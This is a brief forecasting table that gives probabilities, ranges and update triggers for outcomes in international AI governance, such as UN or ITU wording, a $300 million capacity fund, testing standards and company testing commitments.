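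| Question | Forecast | Range | Evidence that should raise it | Evidence that should lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN or ITU wording | 97% | 93–99% | Little room to rise | Governments let the Dialogue lapse after May 2027: 94% |
| Capacity fund of $300 million | 9% | 3–20% | One donor or company pledges $100 million: 25% | The new Secretary-General drops the idea: 4% |
| Technical standard | 17% | 5–35% | A bloc files a joint proposal on test languages in 2027: 26% | No such proposal by the 2028 assembly: 6% |
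| Vote on tests | 2% | Under 1–6% | The United States and China open testing talks to other states: 8% | Little room to fall |
| Block or delay | 15% | 5–35% | Rich states propose limits on open-weight models: 40% | No contested text by the end of 2028: 7% |
| Company testing | 10% | 3–22% | A regional group makes tests in its languages a condition of sale: 30% | No published results from the New Delhi pledges by 2028: 6% |
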